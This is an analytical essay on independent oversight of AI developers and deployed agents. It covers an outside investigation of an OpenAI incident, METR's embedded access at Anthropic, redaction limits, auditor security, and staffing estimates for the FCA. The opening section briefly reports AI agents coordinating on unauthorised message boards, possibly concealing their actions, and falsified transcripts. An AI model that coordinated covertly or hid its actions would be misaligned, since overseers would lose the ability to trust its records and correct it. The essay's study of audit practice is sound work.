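The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the incident, such as which models took part and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July 2026. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one.

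The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though it had agreed at the start that they could describe the general scope and terms. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

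Critics objected to calling the investigation independent because OpenAI chose the period, agreed to the questions, selected the data, and could refuse to invite the team back if it disliked the findings. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that agents had begun coordinating before the period for which they had good records. One suggested model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents and can legally demand evidence.

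The investigators do not claim to have explained how the behaviour arose, and they list what they were not allowed to examine. They see value in involving outsiders while a company is still investigating. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. Redwood Research says the access "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigation.

The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, because a company that can end the relationship has influence even if it never asks for a change. But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account. The team also published findings that embarrassed the company, including the falsified transcripts. As Platformer points out, OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. The investigators therefore had little to bargain with beyond their reputation, which is an argument for giving such teams legal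 powers.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

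Anthropic can still require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. This is a clear improvement on the terms at OpenAI, under which any non-public fact could be removed.

Few evaluators have these rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the highest tier. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

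Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave. METR has no such protection. The comparison would be closer if a law guaranteed the access or a regulator employed the team.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests that access on a company's terms does not prevent reviewers from disagreeing with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but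 found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Redactions can still weaken a published result. For a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Readers learned METR's overall view that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but they could not fully check how METR reached it.

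Deep access also creates a security problem, because an attacker could steal a developer's secrets from its auditor. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server reachable from the internet. A flaw in an app built with AI silently switched off the login check, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data. Across its disclosed incidents, METR believes attackers accessed none of its most sensitive data, although they could have accessed some sensitive model output. Any law that mandates access for auditors will probably also have to set security requirements, and small auditors may struggle to pay for them.

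### Auditing a developer and auditing a deployed agent

Most of this new activity concerns a few large developers. A customer who receives somebody else's address from a company's agent needs a different audit, one that examines that company's agent and its records.

| | Audit of a developer | Audit of a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the models and the safeguards around them safe enough? | Did this agent follow this organisation's rules? |
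| Evidence | Internal models, training data, test transcripts, monitors | Runs, permissions, approvals, customer and payment records |
| Likely auditors | METR, public AI institutes, the EU AI Office | Internal audit teams, sector regulators, national authorities |
| Number to audit | A small number of companies | Tens of thousands in UK finance alone |

A good result in the first audit doesn't guarantee a good result in the second, because a well-behaved model can still send the wrong address if the company's software merges two customer records. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could not investigate that case even if they had the time, because they are not allowed to see customer data.

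The number of deployed agents is a separate problem. If the FCA spent one day examining a single agent at each of the 35,500 firms it currently regulates, it would need about 161 people for a year. One day would be enough to read the rules, test a few log entries and interview a manager, but not to review thousands of runs.

Financial supervisors at least have a common list of questions, in a toolkit from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators. Under the toolkit, as summarised by Mondaq, supervisors should consider how complex a system is, how much damage it could do, and whether a person would notice a fault and be able to correct it before it harmed anyone. The toolkit sorts human involvement into four levels, from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act on their own. A firm could claim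 the second-highest level of human control because a person approves every action, but IOSCO warns that overseers may rely too much on AI. Supervisors therefore have to test whether the approver ever refuses anything, which they cannot do with a checklist alone.

### Can tools and company duties replace staff?

Some regulators think they can supervise more without growing in proportion. In a June speech, the FCA argued that legislation "will never keep up" with technology and that stewardship will become a larger part of its role. On this view, companies should collect the evidence and prove that their agents are under control, while the regulator uses software to look for outliers. The EU AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. A tip from an employee can save investigators weeks of searching, but staff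 still have to read the tips and determine which are true.

The approach looks strongest for deployed agents. Suppose the law required each of the 35,500 firms the FCA regulates to report every quarter how many runs its agents completed, how many violations it found and how many planted violations its reviewers caught. The FCA would need about 807 people to visit every firm for five working days a year. If software ranked the reports and the FCA visited only the 1% of firms with the worst reports, it would need about eight.

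Those eight people would visit the firms that reported bad numbers, so they could miss firms that reported few violations because their monitors were poor. The FCA would also need to visit some firms at random and compare their reports with the original logs. Three hundred random visits a year would take another seven people. Fifteen people and a reporting duty would probably protect customers better than 100 inspectors who had to begin each visit by asking what agents the firm used. Firms would bear most of the cost, which seems fair because they also gain from the agents, but the cost could be heavy for a firm with four employees.

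The case that publication duties reduce the work of oversight is weaker for AI developers. There are few companies to rank, unfamiliar incidents don't fit a standard form, and disputes are often about whether a company's own reasoning is sound. In May, METR concluded that the argument in Anthropic's long risk report was inadequate. A duty to publish gave METR something to examine, but finding the weakness still required experts with inside information.
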